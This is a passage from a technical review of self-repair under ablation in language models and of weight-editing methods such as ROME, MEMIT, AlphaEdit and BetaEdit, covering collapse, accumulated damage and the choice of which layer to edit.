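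Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with this method took only six minutes on one graphics processor. However, the researcher must already know the main components, and including unrelated heads among them makes the ranking worse.

### Changing a component by degrees

Removing a component completely gives only two measurements, one before and one after. These are not enough to tell whether a backup does nothing until the main component fails or always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the main component gradually.

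They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed from it in one attribute. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried between 53 and 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. They then set each core neuron to

core value = m − (λ/2) × Δ

where m is the average of the neuron's values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value.

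Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Then m is 4 and Δ is −4, so the core value is 4 + 2λ. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which corresponds to λ = −2. This pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement, which is more than removing its signal about truth. Every common form of ablation corresponds to some value of λ, which Ahmad and colleagues call the dose, and the dose varies with the prompt.

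At each dose, they measured the contributions of later directions, meaning neurons and similar small units that write along a fixed vector. A direction's contribution, E, is the amount by which the margin between the right and wrong verdicts falls when the direction takes the value it would have on the partner statement, with the partner's core dosed in the same way. They found that, for doses between −1 and 1, this contribution approximately follows a straight line:

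E(λ) = own + γ × λ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ describes how that contribution depends on the core's signal. A direction with a negative γ contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and is called a counterweight. A direction with a positive γ is a relay. It passes on the core's signal, so it contributes less when that signal weakens.

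One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. Its fitted contribution to the margin is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core is set to its midpoint, and about zero when the core is fully reversed. At the midpoint, the margin is therefore 0.40 larger than if the neuron's contribution had stayed at −0.79. In an ablation study, this would count as compensation, even though the neuron still lowers the margin.

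Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio may well differ for other components. They conclude that compensation is a fixed opposition already present in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases it.

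The alignment between what the core writes and what a later direction reads, computed from the weights alone, ranks the directions fairly well by the size of their γ. The rank correlations range from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The alignment does not indicate the sign of γ, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay. The same responses also appear in the base versions of the models, before instruction tuning.

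The claim that 68 of 81 directions obey a straight-line law means only that each had a reliable slope, however curved its response. In a better test of straightness, lines fitted to the contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1 were used to predict those at ½ and −½, and explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the new values better. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their data show that the response is smooth, but not that it is a straight line. Past full reversal, the response of most directions flattens.

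They also note in their limitations section that they studied one task, with the answer read from a single token, and that the results may not carry over to other tasks, especially longer generated text. They looked for counterweights only among directions with a recognisable vocabulary, although a counterweight need not have one. In an appendix, they acknowledge that some components may have no coupling in the intact model and become active only after ablation, which their experiments do not rule out.

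### Do backups switch on, or does a counterforce lose its target?

Both 2026 papers studied the IOI circuit, so we can compare their accounts of it. Ahmad and colleagues gradually replaced the outputs of two name movers with their outputs on a prompt where the names were swapped, and measured how ten later heads responded. Seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by a backup name mover at −0.13. This supports the idea that much of the compensation happens because suppression stops.

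Gong and colleagues' own data look gradual too, with no sign of a switch. They turned the name movers down in four equal steps and measured how much removing one backup hurt performance on average at each stage. The effect rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104, with no threshold. The backups were also somewhat active to begin with.

But a straight line does not prove that a component was opposing the answer beforehand. In the invented example above, removing the backup causes a drop of 1 − q. If q falls gradually from 1 to 0, the drop grows from zero in a straight line. This backup has no effect in the intact model, yet it responds in proportion as soon as the main component weakens.

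The two accounts differ in where the line starts. The Mistral neuron starts at −0.79, so it is a standing counterforce. The eight IOI backups start with a combined direct contribution of +0.57 and rise to +1.68, so they help a little at first and then help more. Ahmad and colleagues' word "counterweight" covers both cases because it refers only to the slope. Both kinds of response seem to occur in the IOI circuit, and neither seems negligible, since 1.11 of the response comes from the backups and 1.17 from the other heads. The evidence counts against the idea that a spare component stays idle until the main one has failed completely.

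The papers differ on at least one head, a backup in the model's eleventh layer. When Gong and colleagues removed three name movers, the head's direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for the same head. Both results can be right, because Ahmad and colleagues altered only two name movers and measured the head's total effect, including what passes through later components.

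Varying doses may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported. When a researcher takes the substitute output from a randomly chosen prompt, a prompt with the same answer changes almost nothing, while one with the opposite answer reverses the signal. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this explanation on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found the noise.

It is less clear why training produces this arrangement. Rushing and Nanda suggest iterative inference, the idea that each layer improves a running guess, but they describe this as speculative. If it is right, a later layer would add to a guess that is too weak and subtract from one that is too strong, with or without ablation.

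### How much of self-repair is normalisation?

The 2024 estimate was possibly 30 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues put the share at no more than 4.5 per cent of the effect they audited. The two figures measure different things, so they need not conflict.

Rushing and Nanda deleted heads' outputs, which tends to shorten the final vector. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in a value from the opposite answer, or an exaggerated version of it, which can leave the vector's length unchanged or increase it. Their 4.5 per cent is also the largest share found for three chosen neurons, one in each of three models, not an average over all self-repair.

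The figure comes from a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. On true statements, its contribution was −2.86 in the intact model and rose by 6.94 at the strongest dose. Normalisation multiplied the neuron's direct path to the output by 0.89. Rescaling alone could therefore explain a rise of (0.89 − 1) × (−2.86), or about 0.31, which is 4.5 per cent of 6.94. The contribution also changed from negative to positive, which rescaling cannot cause because it multiplies by a positive number. Ahmad and colleagues say that this audit does not carry over to deletion.

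Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers while holding every normalisation divisor at its value in the intact model. The backups kept 81 per cent of their growth in importance, so about a fifth of that growth depended on normalisation. This is a different quantity from the earlier figures and comes from one circuit in one small model, but it suggests that rescaling will probably matter when a component is deleted. Holding the divisors fixed is a simple way to check.

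### Judging a component by removing it

Ablation measures only how much worse the output gets on these prompts when one component is removed and everything else stays. This is the right measure for a developer who wants to delete exactly that component to save computation, and self-repair is welcome in that case. It is a poor guide to what the component does in the intact model. The name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowers the margin by only 0.28, and a researcher who saw only that drop would think them unimportant.

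The result of testing one component also holds only while the rest of the network stays the same. A developer who tested the eleven IOI heads one by one would expect to lose 0.67 by deleting them all, but would actually lose 1.30. Anyone who prunes several components therefore has to test them together, or repeat the tests after each deletion.

Self-repair causes a different problem when the aim is to get rid of a behaviour. A component may have been the main source of the behaviour even if the behaviour survives its removal. If the behaviour seems to have gone, other components may still produce it on prompts that were not tested. Gong and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on an analysis of the intact model can seem to have removed a behaviour when the network still has another route to it. Conditional co-ablation can help find such routes if the researcher has already identified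 the main one.

The choice of substitute for a component's output deserves more attention than it usually gets. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a helpful head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit, purely through normalisation. Substituting an average output is gentler but not always safe. On the IOI task, it pushed one name mover outside the range between its values on the two prompts of a pair in 40 per cent of cases, and the other in 8 per cent. It is better to try several substitutes, turn the component down gradually, and look at individual prompts as well as the mean.

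A developer also cannot count on self-repair to protect the rest of a network from an edit. Self-repair makes up for only part of the loss even when a component is switched off completely, and components that normally relay its output add to the damage.

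## Why do edits to a single layer damage unrelated behaviour?

Editing one fact changes a weight matrix that processes every token of every text, so the edit also partly affects any input that produces similar activations at that point. The best-known editing methods choose the change that disturbs other inputs least on average. Even so, an error in the code of one method allowed a single edit to ruin a model, and small disturbances from thousands of edits can add up to ruin one too.

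### How ROME rewrites a fact

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a store of keys and values. The vector that W multiplies is the key, and the resulting vector is the value. When the model processes the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the landmark and the value carries facts about it, such as its location in Seattle.

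Suppose a developer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) runs the model on the name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the keys, which gives k*. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v* replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still knows what kind of thing it is. Finally, ROME changes W so that it returns v* for k*:

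new W = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The residual, v* − Wk*, is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys k from Wikipedia text, and it records which directions ordinary keys use most. Researchers call C a covariance, although they do not subtract the average. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number. "Rank-one" means the change is one column times one row.

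For any other key k, the output of W shifts by

d = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

So every other input gets the same residual, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much its key overlaps with k*. The factor is 1 for k* itself, and C⁻¹ is meant to make it small for common keys.

For example, if keys have two numbers and the Wikipedia sample contains two keys, (10, 0) and (0, 1), then C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k* is (1, 1), C⁻¹k* is (0.01, 1) and the denominator is 1.01. The key (10, 0) gets 0.1 / 1.01, or about 0.10 of the residual. Without C it would get 10 / 2, or five times the residual. Using C raises the share for the key (0, 1) from 0.5 to 0.99 of the residual. The sum of the squared shares falls from 25.25 to 0.99, the lowest possible for an edit that returns exactly v*.

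The formula therefore protects the sampled text only on average, so a key in a direction that the sample rarely uses can receive nearly the whole edit. This fits the earlier finding that a sample closer to the model's training data preserved more of its ability in mathematics and code than a Wikipedia sample did.

### How MEMIT writes many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. MEMIT puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the wanted values in M₁, and adds this change to W:

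ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − WK₁

R contains the residuals for all the new facts. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ protects old keys more but makes the new values less exact.

The derivation assumes that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the old pairs of keys and values. MEMIT then computes the best fit to the old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows an error in it if this reduces the disturbance to old keys.

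MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It computes the vector that the stream should contain after layer 8, then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between that vector and the current one. This edit changes what the later layers receive, so MEMIT recomputes the difference before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of it, and so on through layer 8.

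After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6 per cent, compared with 27.0 before the edits. After the same number of edits with ROME, accuracy was 21.0 per cent on the new answers and 0.9 per cent on the unrelated questions. But MEMIT wrote all the facts together, while ROME wrote them one after another, so the comparison doesn't show that MEMIT works for a long series of updates.

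### One edit that ruins a model

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single ROME edit could make each of three models collapse. It counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, was above 1,000. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, reproduced the failure in GPT-2 XL with edits that the earlier papers had not used. Editing the model to say that China is in Antarctica raised perplexity fiftyfold. Two other false edits, which placed Sri Lanka south of Australia and made Paris the capital of Germany, did no such harm. "China" is a single token at the start of its prompt. "Sri Lanka" also starts its prompt but has several tokens, and "Germany" is a single token in the middle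 of a sentence.

Two papers had found the cause in 2024. As Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered, the formula in ROME's published code differs from the one in its paper. The code uses the averaged key k* in some places and, in others, the key k° that the model produces for the prompt without any random text before it:

change in the code = (v* − Wk°) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k°)

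When the same key is on both sides of C⁻¹, the denominator is a weighted sum of squares, so its terms cannot cancel, but they can when the two keys differ. In the example above, if the key without a prefix is (4, −0.03), the denominator is 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01 instead of 1.01, and the unrelated key (10, 0) gets ten times the residual instead of a tenth of it.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured this in real models. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones, while the numerators differed only by a factor of two. The highest perplexity after a collapse was about 26,000, compared with 69 in the unedited model.

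Yang and colleagues also explain why the position of "China" matters. The first token of a text has a very unusual key in these models, perhaps because it can attend only to itself. Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 avoid this kind of collapse because they put a special marker before every text, so the subject is never first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. They could not explain 21 failures out of 21,919 edits to Llama-2, all with subjects that ended in a full stop.

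The fix is to use the same key throughout. With this change, perplexity in GPT-2 XL peaked at 71 for the edits that had caused collapse, and Benz and colleagues found that the China edit also returned to normal values. However, with the corrected code, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in only 5 per cent of these difficult cases. The test prompts still began with the subject, so the model produced the unusual key, which the edit no longer matched. Putting random text before the prompts raised the success rate to 100 per cent, but ordinary users will not do that.

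MEMIT is less prone to this failure. For a single fact, its formula reduces to ROME's with C₀ in place of C and 1 added to the denominator, so the denominator cannot approach zero. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found MEMIT more robust to individual destructive edits.

### Thousands of edits in sequence

Even with the corrected code, damage builds up over successive edits. Gupta and colleagues used the corrected ROME to make 5,000 edits to GPT-J. When they restored the original model before each edit, the method scored 81 per cent on neighbouring facts. When they made the same edits one after another, it scored only 60 per cent, and the updates grew larger as the series went on.

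Some decline is expected because the disturbances add up. If each edit shifted an unrelated output by 1 per cent of its normal size, 10,000 shifts in random directions would add up to about 100 per cent, and 10,000 in the same direction to 100 times the normal size. C doesn't protect earlier edits either, because ROME computes it once from ordinary text and doesn't add the new keys. In the 2024 study of editing at scale, scores on neighbouring facts fell continuously over 2,000 successive MEMIT edits to GPT-J, although ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

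Two studies from 2026 try to say more precisely what goes wrong.

### Damage to the strongest directions of the weights

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple mappings:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mapping measures how much of direction v the input contains, multiplies that by the strength σ, and writes the result along direction u. The mappings with the largest σ are called dominant.

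Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B from only the strongest mappings, which together supplied 5 per cent of the total strength. The rebuilt model kept about 63 per cent of the original's performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Several of these tests have only two possible answers, so guessing may account for part of the score.

They then added random changes of equal size to different groups of input directions. Changes to the strongest directions damaged performance sharply, while changes to the weakest did almost nothing. Because this is an intervention, it shows that direction matters. But each group had the same total strength, so the top groups contained fewer directions and each direction was changed more. Ordinary inputs may also contain more of the strongest directions. The experiment equalised the change to the weights but not the resulting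 change in the layer's output, which later components receive.

In one experiment, researchers made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and GLUE performance were stable at first, fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20. Individual dominant directions of the edited weight matrices rotated gradually until they were nearly at right angles to their original positions. This rotation could explain the start of the decline. A broader measure, which compares the dominant parts of the old and new matrices as a whole, stayed near its initial value until about round 15, too late to explain it.

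In these measurements, the rotation and the collapse happen together, but both could result from updates that are too large. In a separate series of MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the size of one edited matrix rose from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits, and to 20,947 after 10,000. When the accumulated edits are about fifty times as large as the original matrix, they will almost certainly determine the edited matrix's dominant directions, whatever caused the collapse.

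The strongest evidence for the causal claim comes from REVIVE, a remedy that removes every part of an update that reads from or writes to a dominant direction. Across 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with facts from the zsRE dataset, adding REVIVE to MEMIT raised the success rate from 0.08 per cent to 83 per cent. Edited models with REVIVE kept on average 86 per cent of their GLUE performance. Without it, MEMIT's GLUE score was close to zero after 3,000 edits, and even AlphaEdit, which confines edits to directions unused by a sample of stored keys, collapsed after 8,000.

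REVIVE also kept the GPT-J matrix small, at 163 instead of 20,947. Zhang and colleagues see this as a further benefit of protecting the dominant directions, but the model may have survived because of either the direction of the updates or their size. Shrinking ordinary MEMIT updates to the same size, without removing any particular direction, would help separate the two explanations.

### Amplification in weak directions

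Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, locate the weakness almost at the opposite end. They analyse the vectors that a layer produces on many inputs and find the directions in which these vectors vary most and least. For direction number k, they define the relative change as

Rₖ = √n × |cₖ| / σₖ

Here n is the number of inputs, cₖ is the shift that the edit causes in direction k, and σₖ / √n is that direction's typical size before the edit. A shift of 0.01 is ten times the typical size of a direction if that size is 0.001, but only 0.1 per cent of it if that size is 10.

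The theory assumes that some directions are extremely weak, that each edit is small enough for a linear estimate, and that the directions stay roughly fixed. Ren and colleagues support the first assumption with measurements from Llama-3.1-8B, where the strongest direction in a layer was between 4 million and 130 million times as strong as the weakest. Under these assumptions, if successive shifts also point the same way, the relative change in a weak direction grows in proportion to the number of edits. But Ren and colleagues found that weak directions drift quickly under repeated editing, so the third assumption fails in the long series of edits that the theory is meant to explain. They argue that this drift makes the damage worse.

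The amplification theorem follows directly from the definition, since dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result. Amplification does not necessarily harm the model, because even a large shift has no effect if no later component uses its direction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a large R indicates a risk but does not imply a failure.

Their behavioural evidence consists of rank correlations between R and performance as edits accumulate. For ROME, greater amplification went with worse scores on all four measures, with correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. Three of the four correlations were significant for MEMIT, and none were for AlphaEdit. The reported p-values imply that each correlation rests on about nine points. The number of edits is also an obvious common cause, because more edits will tend to raise amplification and lower performance even if neither affects the other.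 Ren and colleagues present the framework as a hypothesis that further work could refute.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because one analyses the weights and the other analyses the vectors that a layer produces. But REVIVE pushes every edit into the weaker directions of the weights, and the models keep working much longer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that disturbing weak directions is the main source of damage, unless the weak directions of the weights differ greatly from those of the layer's vectors. The evidence that the size and direction of accumulated updates matter is currently much stronger than the evidence for amplification in weak directions.

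### Consequences that do not follow

An edit can leave the rest of the model intact and still fail because facts that depend on the edited fact do not change. This problem is the opposite of damage to unrelated behaviour, and a method that reduces one does not necessarily reduce the other.

*SUIT* (2025) compares its editing method with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on 100 single edits from the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues. The table shows the fraction of correct answers.

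| Question about | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, with another name for the subject | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A logical consequence of the edit | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| A fact about the new answer, such as the new club's stadium | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| The edited fact, reached through another subject | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Other facts about the subject, which should not change | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

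MEMIT's score in the first row suggests that many of its edits did not work at all in this set-up. With the other two methods, the model always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the subject, but it got only about a quarter of the logical consequences right. "Which club does the husband of Messi's wife play for?" is an example of a question that reaches the subject through another subject.

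These scores may even be inflated. According to *PropMEND* (2025), the answers to 31.9 per cent of the questions about consequences in its test set appear word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by copying. Copying may also help explain why the average in Huang and colleagues' 2026 results was as high as 63 per cent.

The way ROME works suggests a reason for these failures. The edit responds to the key at the last token of "Messi". In the question about his wife's husband, the subject ends with a different token, which produces a different key. If the model identifies the husband only after the edited layer, the new value does not affect the answer.

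An example from Benz and colleagues fits this account. They edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany, then checked which tokens ranked highest in the stream after each layer. In the original model, a token associated with South Africa first appeared among the top ten at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top token by layer 24. The edit seems to have added a shortcut to one answer without changing the usual process of recall. This is a single case, so it only illustrates the idea.

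Editing can leave a model's unrelated abilities largely intact and still fail to make it apply the new facts to related questions. Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, and found that its accuracy in mathematics stayed close to the original after 100 AlphaEdit edits. But after a series of edits, it answered only 7.6 per cent of the questions about their consequences correctly, compared with 4.4 per cent before any editing. A method that retrieves the new facts and puts them in the prompt, without changing any weights, reached 45.3 per cent, but it takes longer to produce each answer.

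### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used causal tracing to choose which layer ROME edits. Causal tracing runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then runs it again with random noise added to the subject's name, so that the model loses the answer. A third run keeps the noise but restores the original vector at one token and layer. If this brings "Seattle" back, that vector carried the missing information. In GPT-2 XL, the middle layers had the largest effect at the last token of the subject, and the MLP layers contributed more there than attention.

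*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that, in GPT-J, the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where ROME can edit it successfully. For each of 652 facts, the paper compared the tracing effect at each layer with how far an edit there raised the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

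The regression exaggerates the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that one layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures and models. They also designed a task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edit has to make the model answer correctly despite the noise. Tracing results were related to success on that task, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

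A plausible explanation is that an edit can add the new answer to the residual stream at any layer early enough for later layers to use it, wherever the old answer came from. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. These correlations are based on averages for groups of layers, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing could therefore identify a good region of a model to edit and still fail to identify the best layer for a particular fact.

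Tracing can also place the same fact in different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. In the examples from Benz and colleagues, it placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 of GPT-2 XL. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such differences to choose which layers to edit. In GPT-J, tracing found formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule mainly in layers 2 to 4 and particular instances of it in layers 13 to 15, so the paper's method edits the two groups of layers separately.

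A simpler approach is to test each layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer in turn, then looked for one fixed layer that worked well for a whole dataset. This layer usually performed almost as well as the best layer for each fact. The gap was unusually large on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where the fixed layer in GPT-2 XL scored 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the best layer for each fact and 0.69 for the layer chosen by tracing. They also found that a layer chosen on one dataset generally worked on others, although the best layer differed between models.

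Editing success is a poor guide to how much an edit damages unrelated behaviour. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a choice of layers can improve one while worsening the other. In Gemma 3, layers chosen by tracing scored higher than the last three layers on a detailed test of whether edits generalised (75.0 against 70.9), but lower on the matching test of locality, which measures whether unrelated behaviour is preserved (17.4 against 19.8). A developer choosing a layer should therefore make trial edits at several depths and check unrelated behaviour after each one.

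## Can an edit be confined to directions the rest of the network does not use?

An edit can leave a weight matrix's output unchanged for a chosen sample of inputs, but only if that sample leaves some input directions completely unused. In real models, the sample normally uses every direction at least slightly. Editing methods therefore treat weakly used directions as unused, and the resulting errors can add up over thousands of edits.

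These directions belong to the keys, the vectors that enter the edited matrix. The value the edit writes has to lie in a direction that later components use, or it could not change the model's answer. Confining an edit this way limits which inputs trigger it, but not how far its effects spread afterwards.

### Projecting the edit

MEMIT balances the disturbance to old keys against the accuracy of the new values. *AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces this compromise with a constraint. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to preserve, and let P be a projector that removes every direction these keys occupy, so that PK₀ = 0. If the edit has the form DP, where D is any matrix of the right size, then

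(W + DP)K₀ = WK₀ + D(PK₀) = WK₀

The preserved keys therefore return exactly their old values, however large D is.

To estimate P, AlphaEdit collects the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and computes K₀K₀ᵀ. This product has the same free directions as the sample, but its size depends only on the length of a key. Its singular value decomposition gives a set of directions and, for each one, a strength that measures how much the sampled keys use it. An unused direction would have a strength of zero, but exact zeros are rare, so AlphaEdit counts every direction with a strength below a cut-off as free. The cut-off is 0.01 in the paper and 0.02 in the released code. P is then UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the free directions.

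The best edit under this constraint is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + βI)⁻¹

As in MEMIT, K₁ contains the new keys and R contains the gaps between the wanted and current values. Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, which AlphaEdit protects with a penalty instead of the projector. I is the identity matrix, and β, typically 10, keeps the update small and the inverse stable. The formula omits MEMIT's C₀ term because an exact projector would make it zero.

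### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the preserved key is (1, 0), the new key is (1, 1), and the edit should change the new key's output by r. The smallest weight change that does this is r × (0.5, 0.5), which also shifts the preserved key's output by 0.5r. The projector keeps only the second number of a key, so the smallest projected change is r × (0, 1). This still changes the new key's output by r but leaves the preserved key's output unchanged.

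| Key | Shift from the smallest edit | Shift from the projected edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), preserved | 0.5r | 0 |
| (1, 1), new | r | r |
| (1, 0.3), not in the sample | 0.65r | 0.3r |
| (0, 1), not in the sample | 0.5r | r |

The key (1, 0.3) still shifts by 0.3r because it lies partly in the free direction. Projection reduces the shift for this key but doubles it for (0, 1). Projection therefore moves the disturbance from inputs that resemble the sample to inputs that don't, which is a poor trade-off if the sample omits something users need, such as program code.

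If the sample contains both (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the keys span the whole plane, so no direction is free and an exact projector would block every edit. But the weaker direction has a strength of only 0.005 in K₀K₀ᵀ, so AlphaEdit would treat it as free. An edit along that direction that changes the new key's output by r shifts the outputs of the two sampled keys by about 0.05r each, in opposite directions. This error on keys the method is supposed to protect is called leakage.

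### How well the protection works

AlphaEdit's results show that protection is incomplete. After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 98.9 per cent of the time, but its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got almost the same figures. CounterFact's control questions are about subjects closely related to the edited one, whose keys probably resemble the new key. On the zsRE dataset, where the controls are easier, Suresh and Hariharan found no loss.

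Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, the success rate was between 48 and 49 per cent in all four models, about what guessing between the old and new answers would give. But by 10,000 edits it had recovered to 97.8 per cent for GPT-J and 69.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Further editing is unlikely to repair a ruined model, so the figures at 5,000 may reflect a fault in the test. Suresh and Hariharan leave this question open.

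They repeated their general benchmarks every 1,000 edits, which makes those results more informative. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that only sound unsafe.

AlphaEdit also did poorly on two newer models, Gemma-2 2B and Phi-3. In Gemma-2 2B, only 45 per cent of the CounterFact edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan suspect a normalisation layer that rescales the MLP's output before it enters the residual stream. This layer could distort the new value, but it could not undo the protection of the sampled keys, because the MLP's output for those keys is unchanged and rescaling it gives the same result as before. The failure on Phi-3 is hard to interpret because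 the unedited model already scored near chance on the same test.

### Leakage over many edits

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured leakage as the total change in the outputs for the preserved keys:

leakage = ‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − V₀‖

V₀ contains the original outputs, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. In Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew over 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. This can happen because AlphaEdit no longer penalises disturbance to the old keys. It allows edits along any direction below the cut-off, even if the sample uses that direction slightly.

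BetaEdit restores the penalty, so that the projector excludes strong directions and the penalty discourages the use of weaker ones. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes P, typically every 1,000 edits:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (βI + (K₁K₁ᵀ + C)P)⁻¹, where C = λK₀K₀ᵀ + sum of KᵢKᵢᵀ over earlier edits

The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the new answer ranked first. Liu and colleagues applied the edits one at a time, and all three methods included a penalty for disturbing earlier edits.

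| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |

AlphaEdit failed sooner than MEMIT in two of the three models, so projection alone is not a reliable advantage. With BetaEdit, Llama-3-8B still scored 57.4 on MMLU after 10,000 edits, while collapsed models scored 10. But its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent.

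Removing either the restored penalty or the projection against earlier edits made Llama-3-8B collapse by 5,000 edits. When Liu and colleagues added the projection against earlier edits to MEMIT and two similar methods, all three still worked after 10,000 edits. They also proved that protecting earlier keys keeps the total change to the weights smaller, as long as successive updates do not point against one another.

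Liu and colleagues also tried to limit MEMIT's updates in other ways, such as doubling its penalty or protecting randomly chosen keys instead of those of earlier edits. Total change grew more slowly, but editing became less successful. The damage from accumulated edits therefore seems to depend on both their size and which directions are protected.

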